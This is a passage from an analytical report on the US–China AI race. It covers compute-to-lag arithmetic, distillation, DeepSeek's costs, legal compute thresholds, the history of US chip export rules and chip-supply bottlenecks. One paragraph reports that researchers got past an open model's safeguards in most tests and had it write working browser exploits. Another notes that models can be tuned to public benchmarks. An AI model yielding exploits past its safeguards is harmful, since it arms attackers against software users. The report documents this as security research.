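| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Wang's judgment of Chinese labs overall | 6–9 months |

Most of these lags compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi. Amazon's open model trailed Moonshot's despite Amazon's huge holdings of AI chips and the United States' lead in compute.

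Growth rates allow a rough comparison between a compute ratio of seven or nine to one and a delay of a few months. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, the historical rate that Sastry and colleagues cite, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute would need 19 months to reach the leader's present level. Bogaart and colleagues report that the world's quarterly additions of AI compute have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that slower pace, the same developer would need 29 months. So if compute were all that mattered, the best Chinese models would be about two years behind.

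### How Chinese labs stay close

Part of the answer is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. If training compute also quadruples every year, then "effective compute", meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows about elevenfold. A lab with less compute but equally good methods would then be behind by

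years behind = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Compute gap between labs | Months behind if training compute grows 4-fold a year | Months behind if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 11 | 13 |
| 3.5 to 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 1.75 to 1 | 3 | 3 |

Individual companies train models, so the national gap in the top row doesn't measure the gap between labs. American compute is divided among several leading labs and many other companies, and much of it is used to serve customers. The middle row is Parrack's estimate that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. That figure depends heavily on which labs one compares. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of the smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu (now known abroad as Z.ai), combined.

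The bottom row shows what remains if the Chinese lab can also halve its compute needs by learning from the leader's models. In this technique, called distillation, developers have a strong model generate large numbers of answers and train their own model on them. *Keeping up with the GPTs* weakly suggests, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut compute needs several-fold.

Training a smaller model on a larger model's answers works better for narrow skills than for broad ones. DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model. The model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97% for R1, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 72%. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on the mathematics problems but only 34% on the science questions.

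Distillation requires a modest amount of text. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) offers some evidence that Chinese labs depend on distillation. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. One of the newspaper's unnamed sources says this is partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation.

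The table assumes that all labs have equally good methods at the same time, which is not obvious. Scarcity may force labs with less compute to be more efficient, as with DeepSeek's technique for shrinking the stored record of a conversation. These labs can also copy others' methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs followed with similar models within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

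Epoch AI doubts that any of this favors the poorer labs enough to offset a tenfold gap. Rich labs also read published papers and study open models. They can test more ideas, and some inventions, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute in larger training runs. They also pay better, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. And MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if copying were enough.

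Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the point more strongly, arguing that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute and cannot replace it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, but this part of its argument agrees with Epoch AI's.

Chinese labs also use chips outside China. When chips are tallied by location, a rented chip in Malaysia counts as Malaysian, even if Moonshot trains on it. According to The Business Times's sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. If Moonshot is right, renting chips abroad has offset part of the effect of export controls.

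The models may also be further apart than general benchmarks suggest. Developers can tune a model to public tests, on purpose or by accident, which probably helps explain why the LessWrong post found a gap about four months longer on private ones. For example, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro second in the world at launch (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), but it came only 13th on Agent Arena, which uses more than 17,500 real work sessions and looks at whether users confirmed success, complained or had to correct the model. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported the Agent Arena ranking (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Raschka adds that American labs may have reached Kimi's score earlier with models they had not released.

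There are enough partial explanations to account for almost any gap, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. The arithmetic does show that a country can have a large lead in compute and a lead of only a few months in models. It can also be used to check predictions. *2028* suggests that if Washington closes the loopholes in its export controls and stops distillation, the American lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months. It cites an estimate that the United States would then have about 11 times China's compute. Even if the gap between the leading labs were that large, the formula would give a lead of 12 to 15 months. A two-year lead would also require American labs to keep their methods secret or to pull ahead by using AI in their own research.

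### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, became the standard example of clever engineering making up for scarce compute. According to its December 2024 technical report, the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million.

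DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each chip must have averaged roughly 330 trillion operations a second. That is a third of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, an ordinary rate for a training run. Five months earlier, Meta had reported 30.8 million H100-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, eleven times as many. Most of the difference is because Meta's model used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token.

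V3 also performed well, scoring 94.1 on SemiAnalysis's composite of four benchmarks, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 about ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. A week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day.

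Many people concluded that export controls had failed, or that the leading American labs had been spending far more on compute than necessary. If a Chinese lab could match OpenAI with 2,048 deliberately weakened chips, restricting the number or speed of chips seemed pointless.

Others thought V3 was about what one should expect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual yearly decline. The $5.6 million also covers only part of the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek's own report says the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, which take up most of a typical lab's compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

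Later results mostly support this second interpretation. If engineering could replace compute, the lag should have kept shrinking after R1, which was 130 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure. It hasn't shrunk much. The LessWrong post found the gap smallest around the time of R1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older, although AISI found that the gap in hacking had been 6–10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

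However, the lag hasn't grown much either, after four years of controls. Engineers at DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors, who now build on one another's published work, deserve some of the credit.

These labs are short of compute because of limited capital as well as export controls, according to Chan's written testimony to the House Select Committee on China. Removing every export control would not give Moonshot or DeepSeek as much money as the largest American technology companies spend. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Brookings puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion.

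### Getting there first, and running more copies

A lead in compute can be valuable even if others catch up within a few months. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the best explanation of why. When training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford to reach any given capability, which the paper calls the access effect. The same improvement lets the richest developers get more capability from their existing budgets, which it calls the performance effect. The richest developers therefore tend to reach each new capability first, even though others eventually reach it too.

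Hacking ability has spread in this way. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the method. They work for Anthropic, but Epoch AI also got GLM-5.3 to write working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had time to fix some of the flaws in those five months, and compute probably helped give them that time.

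Compute also limits how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and military. The ratio could be higher if both countries spent the same amount of compute on research. For example, if China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research, China has half a unit left for running models and the United States has eight and a half, or 17 times as much.

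This assumes that all American compute is available for national purposes, when much of it serves paying customers around the world. It also gives more weight to the amount of compute than to how it is used. Brookings observes that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI first than about developing efficient models and getting them into factories, schools and hospitals. Having nine times as many AI workers would be a smaller advantage if American companies were slower to put them to use.

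A downloaded model still needs chips to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 TB even at 4 bits each. Just holding them in memory takes five Nvidia B300s or 18 H100s. A government that cannot stop a model from spreading can still affect how widely a rival uses it by restricting the rival's access to chips.

The advantage may also reinforce itself. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and he thinks the long-run gap depends more on economics than on ability. A lab with more customers earns more money to spend on compute. Epoch AI adds that the richest labs can run more copies of their best models as researchers, so the gap in capability might widen even if the gap in compute doesn't.

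### Legal thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. American rules have used a threshold ten times as high. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reporting above 10²⁶ operations, and California's SB 53, signed in 2025, uses the same figure to define a "frontier model".

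DeepSeek's R1 shows that a capable model can fall below a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used less than half of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while o1 used about four times that number. The two models scored similarly on several benchmarks, but only o1 would have triggered the presumption.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. One of her examples is Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Aya 23 came from the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer, which Hooker led at the time. If policymakers must use compute thresholds, she recommends adjusting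 them as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require only 10²⁵ in about 27 months and would be just as dangerous, so a fixed compute threshold quickly goes out of date.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter. It correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. Testing for dangerous abilities is more informative, but it requires a finished model and would be expensive to run on the thousands of small models released each year. Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, and base any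 restrictions on the results of that examination.

This answer works well for the EU's version, because a developer above the line can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line or change the number. A fixed threshold with no such provisions is much harder to defend. The filter also depends on big developers reaching new abilities first. It will catch the first model that can do something dangerous far more reliably than the tenth, which may be a cheap copy. Distillation makes this worse, because the count of operations for a copy excludes those used to train the model it learned from.

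Heavy use of compute at inference is a problem for both versions. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys techniques that developers apply to a finished model, such as giving it tools or having it reason step by step. Most of them improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have.

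Simply repeating a task can help almost as much when a computer can check the answers. If a model has a 5% chance of writing a working attack and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, or 92% after fifty attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. The attacker uses fifty times as much compute on the task, but none of it counts toward the legal thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

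## What happened when rules drew lines by chip specification and number?

BIS's export rules set thresholds for chips, while the EU's and California's apply to training runs. A designer who knows the limit can change a chip to stay under it. Nvidia did so after the October 2022 rule and again after the October 2023 rule, and sold China more than 1.7 million redesigned AI chips in two and a half years.

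### October 2022: speed and links

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, reaches 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second, so BIS probably set the thresholds with that chip in mind. The H100 is well above both.

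The limit on links was based on the assumption that a fast chip with slow links would be much less useful for training large models. Requiring both conditions also kept gaming cards out of the rule, because they had become very fast but had only slow links to other chips.

Nvidia therefore had to get below only one limit to sell in China, and it chose link speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the resulting chips, the A800 and the H800, as roughly equal to the A100 and the H100 in arithmetic. Both exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. Nvidia slowed the links among the eight chips inside a server, but not the connections between servers, which were already several times slower.

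The H800's slower links did little to slow a capable team, since DeepSeek's chips ran at a typical fraction of their peak speed while training V3. Slower links might matter more in a run with ten times as many chips, but DeepSeek didn't need that many for V3.

BIS restricted both chips after a year. By then Chinese customers had bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, by ChinaTalk's estimate from Epoch AI's data. Together these chips were equivalent to 155,000 H100s, about two and a half times what China had bought in A100s during the two years before the controls. The A100 figure is the least certain of these, and worldwide demand for AI chips jumped after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Still, China was legally buying much more computing power after the first controls than before them.

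### October 2023: performance density and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about links and added a measure called performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimeters

Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts toward the area. BIS was worried that buyers would collect many small, efficient chips, each below the TPP limit, and join them into something as powerful as a restricted chip. A small chip with a lot of computing power has a high performance density, so BIS could restrict it even if its TPP was modest. For data center chips going to China, the two measures worked together like this:

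| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A license, which BIS would normally refuse |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A license, which BIS would normally refuse |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days before shipping |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days before shipping |
| Any other combination | | No license under these limits |

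The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of about 814 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of 19. Nvidia made the H20 from the same die by disabling many of its computing cores, which brought the TPP down to 2,368, just below the 2,400 line. Disabled circuits still count as die area, so the performance density fell to 2.9, just below the 3.2 line. A large, partly disabled die could therefore stay under a density limit that BIS had designed to catch small, efficient ones.

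CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists three more data center and gaming chips that Nvidia made by disabling links or cores: the L20, the L2 and the GeForce RTX 4090D. Intel did the same with its Gaudi 2, Gaudi 3 and Data Center GPU Max.

The 2023 rule put no limit on memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100, which made the H20 good for inference. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025.

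| Period | Nvidia chip | Legal sales to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

In purely numerical terms, the 2023 rule had some success. Legal sales of the redesigned chips averaged roughly 13,000 H100e a month under the 2022 rule and 12,000 under the 2023 rule. World production was growing fast during those years, so China's share shrank even though its supply stayed nearly flat.

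Comparing memory bandwidth gives the opposite result. Those H20s could read as much data per second as 1.8 million H100s, while all the A800s and H800s together matched fewer than 200,000. From December 2024, BIS required a license to export a stack of HBM to China by itself, but until April 2025 exporters could still send an H20 containing 96 GB of HBM without one.

The Trump administration imposed a license requirement on the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss as a result. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025), a Washington think tank, objected that Nvidia had designed the chip to meet American requirements and that banning it anyway would hand the Chinese market to Nvidia's competitors there. ITIF also called the H20 comparable to the H100, though this is true only of its memory, not its arithmetic performance.

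Later that year the administration reversed itself and approved H20 exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. But a Chinese buyer would compare it with Huawei's chips, not Nvidia's other products. The H20 has a fifth of the Ascend 910C's TPP but 25% more memory bandwidth, so it could compete with China's best chip at producing tokens. The reopening doesn't seem to have led to many sales, since ChinaTalk counts H20 purchases only up to April 2025.

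### The same limits caught ordinary processors

While Nvidia was designing chips to fit under the 2023 limits, some chips that BIS probably never meant to control exceeded them. CSET checked more than 900 products and found that the limits applied to several general-purpose processors (CPUs), the kind of chip that runs a laptop or an ordinary server. Three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 appeared to need a full license for export to China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need advance notice.

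CPUs crossed the line because their designers were adding circuits for multiplying matrices. In a typical AI server, one CPU coordinates four or more AI chips, and moving data between them takes time. A CPU that does some of the AI work itself avoids that delay, and programmers find it easier to write for. Alibaba's cloud business was advertising Xeon CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for inference, and the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia chips with Xeons in some applications.

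Working out a CPU's TPP is hard because manufacturers rarely publish the number of operations per second. An exporter has to multiply the operations per core in each clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. But a CPU has a base clock speed and a faster "boost" speed, and CSET found that BIS had not specified which to use. A processor with 64 cores, each performing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, would have a TPP of about 2,000 at a base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, below the 2,400 line, and about 3,000 at a boost speed of 2.9 gigahertz, above it. Performance density is also hard to work out because it depends on die area, which CSET could not find for every chip.

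Exempting CPUs would let China buy more chips for inference and free some of its AI chips for training. Keeping the controls could push Chinese customers toward domestic processors and hurt Intel, which earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China. CSET expected Intel and AMD to respond as Nvidia had, by disabling the matrix circuits in versions for China. Intel already had experience with this kind of change, having disabled one set of instructions on a consumer processor in 2021 for reasons unrelated to export controls.

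### A quota for each country

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited how much computing power whole countries could buy. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule aimed to keep the ingredients of advanced AI from adversaries and to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) listed 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, whose companies could expect approval. China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusal. Every other country, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, got 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027.

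A country's allocation of 790 million TPP was equivalent to about 49,900 H100 chips. Once a country had used up its allocation, BIS would deny further licenses. A government that aligned its export controls and security standards with Washington's could get up to twice as much, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described as 100,000 advanced chips of the time.

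The allocation limited only part of a country's computing power. BIS counted only licensed chips, so it excluded orders small enough to need no license, up to about 1,700 H100s per recipient per year. It also excluded chips exported before 2025. Companies could apply for "validated end user" status, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that those with this status would have received their own allocations. The big American cloud companies were obvious candidates. The national quota would therefore mainly have limited local companies that wanted to build large data centers themselves.

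The quota would also have become outdated within its three-year term. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* (McGuire, January 2026) estimated that a million H200s would be enough for the largest AI data center in the world. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so a country's entire quota through 2027 would have covered a twentieth of that number. By Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, Nvidia ships an average of more than 60,000 H100 equivalents a day, which is more than the entire quota.

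Newer chips would have used up a country's allowance faster. The B300's TPP counts its 4-bit speed, so a country could have bought only about 14,600 B300s. On 8-bit work, these would have matched roughly 33,000 H100s rather than 50,000.

BIS never enforced the rule, so no country ever reached its quota. Companies had until mid-May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and American allies had protested. Commerce called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as Jenner & Block reports, and said it would hold back American innovation. Commerce also objected on diplomatic grounds that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export risks.

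The rule stayed on the books for another 18 months after Commerce announced plans to rescind it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to look into the announcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet ready for review, but that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the law required Commerce to submit to Congress. Commerce had not done so.

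Since 2023, BIS had required a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced that text with a license requirement for all countries. When BIS stopped enforcing the new text, it was unclear to exporters whether the old requirement still applied to, say, a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, more than a year later, that the old requirement still applied.

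In November 2026, BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the worldwide license requirement and the quotas. According to Morrison Foerster, two parts survived: an exception for companies that manufacture chips, and the worldwide reach of American authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The national quotas never limited a sale, so nobody can say whether they would have worked.

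### January 2026: old chips, in limited numbers

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra reports. BIS put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must be below both 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. McGuire's summary of the rule has "or" where the regulation has "and". Under "or", Nvidia could sell China a chip with several times the H200's arithmetic speed as long as its memory was slow.

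IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that BIS uses the two limits to approximate how useful a chip is for training advanced models. The policy also assumes that the United States can safely sell chips that are far enough behind its own best, provided American customers get more of them.

A long list of conditions comes with the review:

- The applicant's shipments of the product to China can total no more than 50% of its shipments to American customers, counted from the product's launch.
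- The sale must not delay any American customer's order for an advanced chip, or divert foundry capacity from American customers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must certify that no military or intelligence user will get access to the chips, even remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States before they leave for China.

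The last condition means that an H200 made in Taiwan must go to the United States before it can go to China. BIS still normally refuses direct shipments to China from other countries.

BIS wrote the 50% cap in terms of TPP, but the cap compares sales of the same chip in two countries, so the TPP cancels out and the cap is a count of chips. Each product has its own cap, and older products qualify too. McGuire cites estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s and 2 million H100s in the United States, which would allow China about a million of each.

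By ChinaTalk's count, a million H200s would have more than twice the computing power of all the AI chips that China had legally bought from foreign companies since 2020. McGuire estimates that they would raise the AI compute installed in China in 2026 to 250% above what domestic chips alone would provide. CNAS (2026) similarly estimates a cap of almost 900,000 H200-equivalents and Chinese production of less than half that. McGuire calculates that if BIS later applied the same formula to Blackwell chips, China could buy 2.5 million GB300s, adding over 1,000% to a year's domestic supply.

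McGuire also says the rule permits chips 13 times as powerful as before. That figure appears to come from dividing 21,000 by 1,600, the lowest limit in the 2023 rule. Compared with the H20, which Nvidia had been selling, the H200 has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth.

His main objection is to the certifications. HBM is so scarce that an exporter could hardly promise in good faith that chips made for China would not delay American orders. The most likely buyers include Tencent, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company, so a promise to keep the chips from the military would be hard to believe. He argues that Commerce has few ways to prove any of these promises false. Officials would block most sales if they took the conditions seriously, and otherwise the conditions would protect nothing. CNAS likewise calls the safeguards "almost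 entirely unenforceable". McGuire would rather ban all AI chip exports to China.

CSIS's *Export Controls* describes the concern that making H200s for China could use up capacity Nvidia needs to make better chips for American customers. A million H200s contain as much high-bandwidth memory as 490,000 B300s, which could do the 8-bit work of 1.1 million H100s or the 4-bit work of 3.3 million. The loss would be smaller if Nvidia filled the orders from existing stock. However, the certification on diverted capacity covers only foundry capacity, so a memory shortage would count under the rule only if it delayed an American order.

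The government and its supporters defended the trade. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" and argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) contends that China's government wants its companies to buy domestic chips even if they are worse, so the American ban had been giving Beijing what it wanted. It also points out that the H200 belongs to a chip family from 2022 and that Nvidia had since moved on to Blackwell. Hsu, in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, argues that denying China individual chips now matters less than data centers, power and speed of deployment.

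The H200 is well behind Nvidia's best chips, as ITIF says, but AI Frontiers notes that it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about 2 million H200s.

Most of those orders seem to have gone unfilled. ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its tally of Chinese purchases in spring 2026 because the orders' regulatory status was still unresolved. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's new interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. "No longer" implies that Nvidia had shipped some, but how many is unclear. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) adds that Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from AI chips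 for Chinese data centers.

Nvidia can afford this for now. It reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. That weakens the argument that controls are leaving American chipmakers short of revenue, but it doesn't address ITIF's longer-term worry about Chinese competitors.

### Which limits held

BIS's 2022 rule restricted only chips that were both fast and well connected, so Nvidia could avoid the restriction by reducing either one. Under the 2026 rule, a designer has to limit both arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth for a chip to be permitted. The rule doesn't limit links or memory capacity, so Nvidia could in principle have improved those instead.

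However, the sales cap closes off that route. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so a cap of half its American sales would allow none in China. BIS also restricted the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. The A800, the H800 and the H20 would all have failed these tests. Despite complaints about its certifications, the January 2026 rule is the only one of the four that stops companies from designing a new chip around it.

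The 2023 rule came closest to doing what BIS intended, but only for training. It kept the arithmetic speed of legal chips far below the H100's, which is consistent with the DeepSeek founder's complaint about the ban on advanced chips. But CSET quotes BIS as worrying about China's "development and deployment" of AI models. Deployment means running inference, and the rule allowed Nvidia to sell China 1.5 million chips that were very good at inference.

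Few chips seem to have been sold under the 2026 rule. That is a success if the government wanted to keep computing power from China, but not if it wanted to sell older chips under supervision and collect a fee. Even if the goal was to keep computing power from China, the rule may not be the reason sales are low. McGuire predicted that strict enforcement would block most sales, but ITIF's account of Beijing's preferences would also explain the low number, and the shipment figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

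## What limits how many AI chips the world can make?

Whether making chips for China takes capacity away from American customers, as the January 2026 rule forbids, depends on whether the factories have any to spare. An AI chip needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and time on a packaging line, and a shortage of any one of them limits the number of finished chips:

number of chips = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (chips the packaging lines can assemble)

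Suppose Nvidia has 2 million Blackwell dies, 6 million memory stacks and enough packaging capacity for 900,000 chips. Each chip takes two dies and eight stacks, so there are enough dies for a million chips but only enough memory for 750,000. Extra packaging capacity would not increase output. If Nvidia bought another 1.2 million stacks, it could make 900,000 chips, and packaging would become the limit. The actual shortage has shifted in much the same way since 2023.

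### Packaging, then electricity, then wafers and memory

After ChatGPT's release, orders for AI chips grew faster than TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins logic dies to memory. CNAS identifies this step as the limit on production in 2023. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* collects industry estimates. These put capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process for AI chips, at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase.

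In 2024 and 2025, the most common obstacle was electricity. AI companies could get chips more easily than data centers with enough power to run them. This varied by company. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that February that the limit "goes back and forth."

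By May 2026, CNAS judged that advanced logic wafers and memory had become the tightest constraints on AI chip production. Rental prices support this, since renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though computing normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive.

The electricity shortage may have contributed to the chip shortage. CNAS points out that a company that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

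### Where production was held back in 2025

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 covers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips. Epoch AI counted the chips each company sold and added those in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It then worked out how much silicon, memory and packaging each type of chip needs, and compared the totals with world supply a few months earlier, when the factories would have been making the parts.

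| Input | How Epoch AI estimated world supply | Supply for 2025's chips | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (3–5 nm) | TSMC's revenue divided by the price of a wafer, plus about 10% for other foundries | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| HBM | Micron's public estimates of the market's size | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | Industry estimates of monthly capacity | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |

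Many of these inputs, such as wafer prices and the share of dies that work, are estimates. Epoch AI gave each one a plausible range, ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, and reported the median. Its fuller *Methodology* assumes logic wafers are finished 10 weeks before a chip ships, while the original estimate allowed 16 weeks. The gap between 12% and 90% is much too large for such choices to matter.

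AI chips used 12 percent of the advanced logic supply, or about 400,000 wafers. Most of the rest went into phones, laptops and ordinary processors, so an AI chip designer who wanted more logic dies could outbid a phone maker for them. Designers could not get more packaging or HBM this way, because AI chips were already using almost all of both. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM, not logic, limited AI chip production in 2025.

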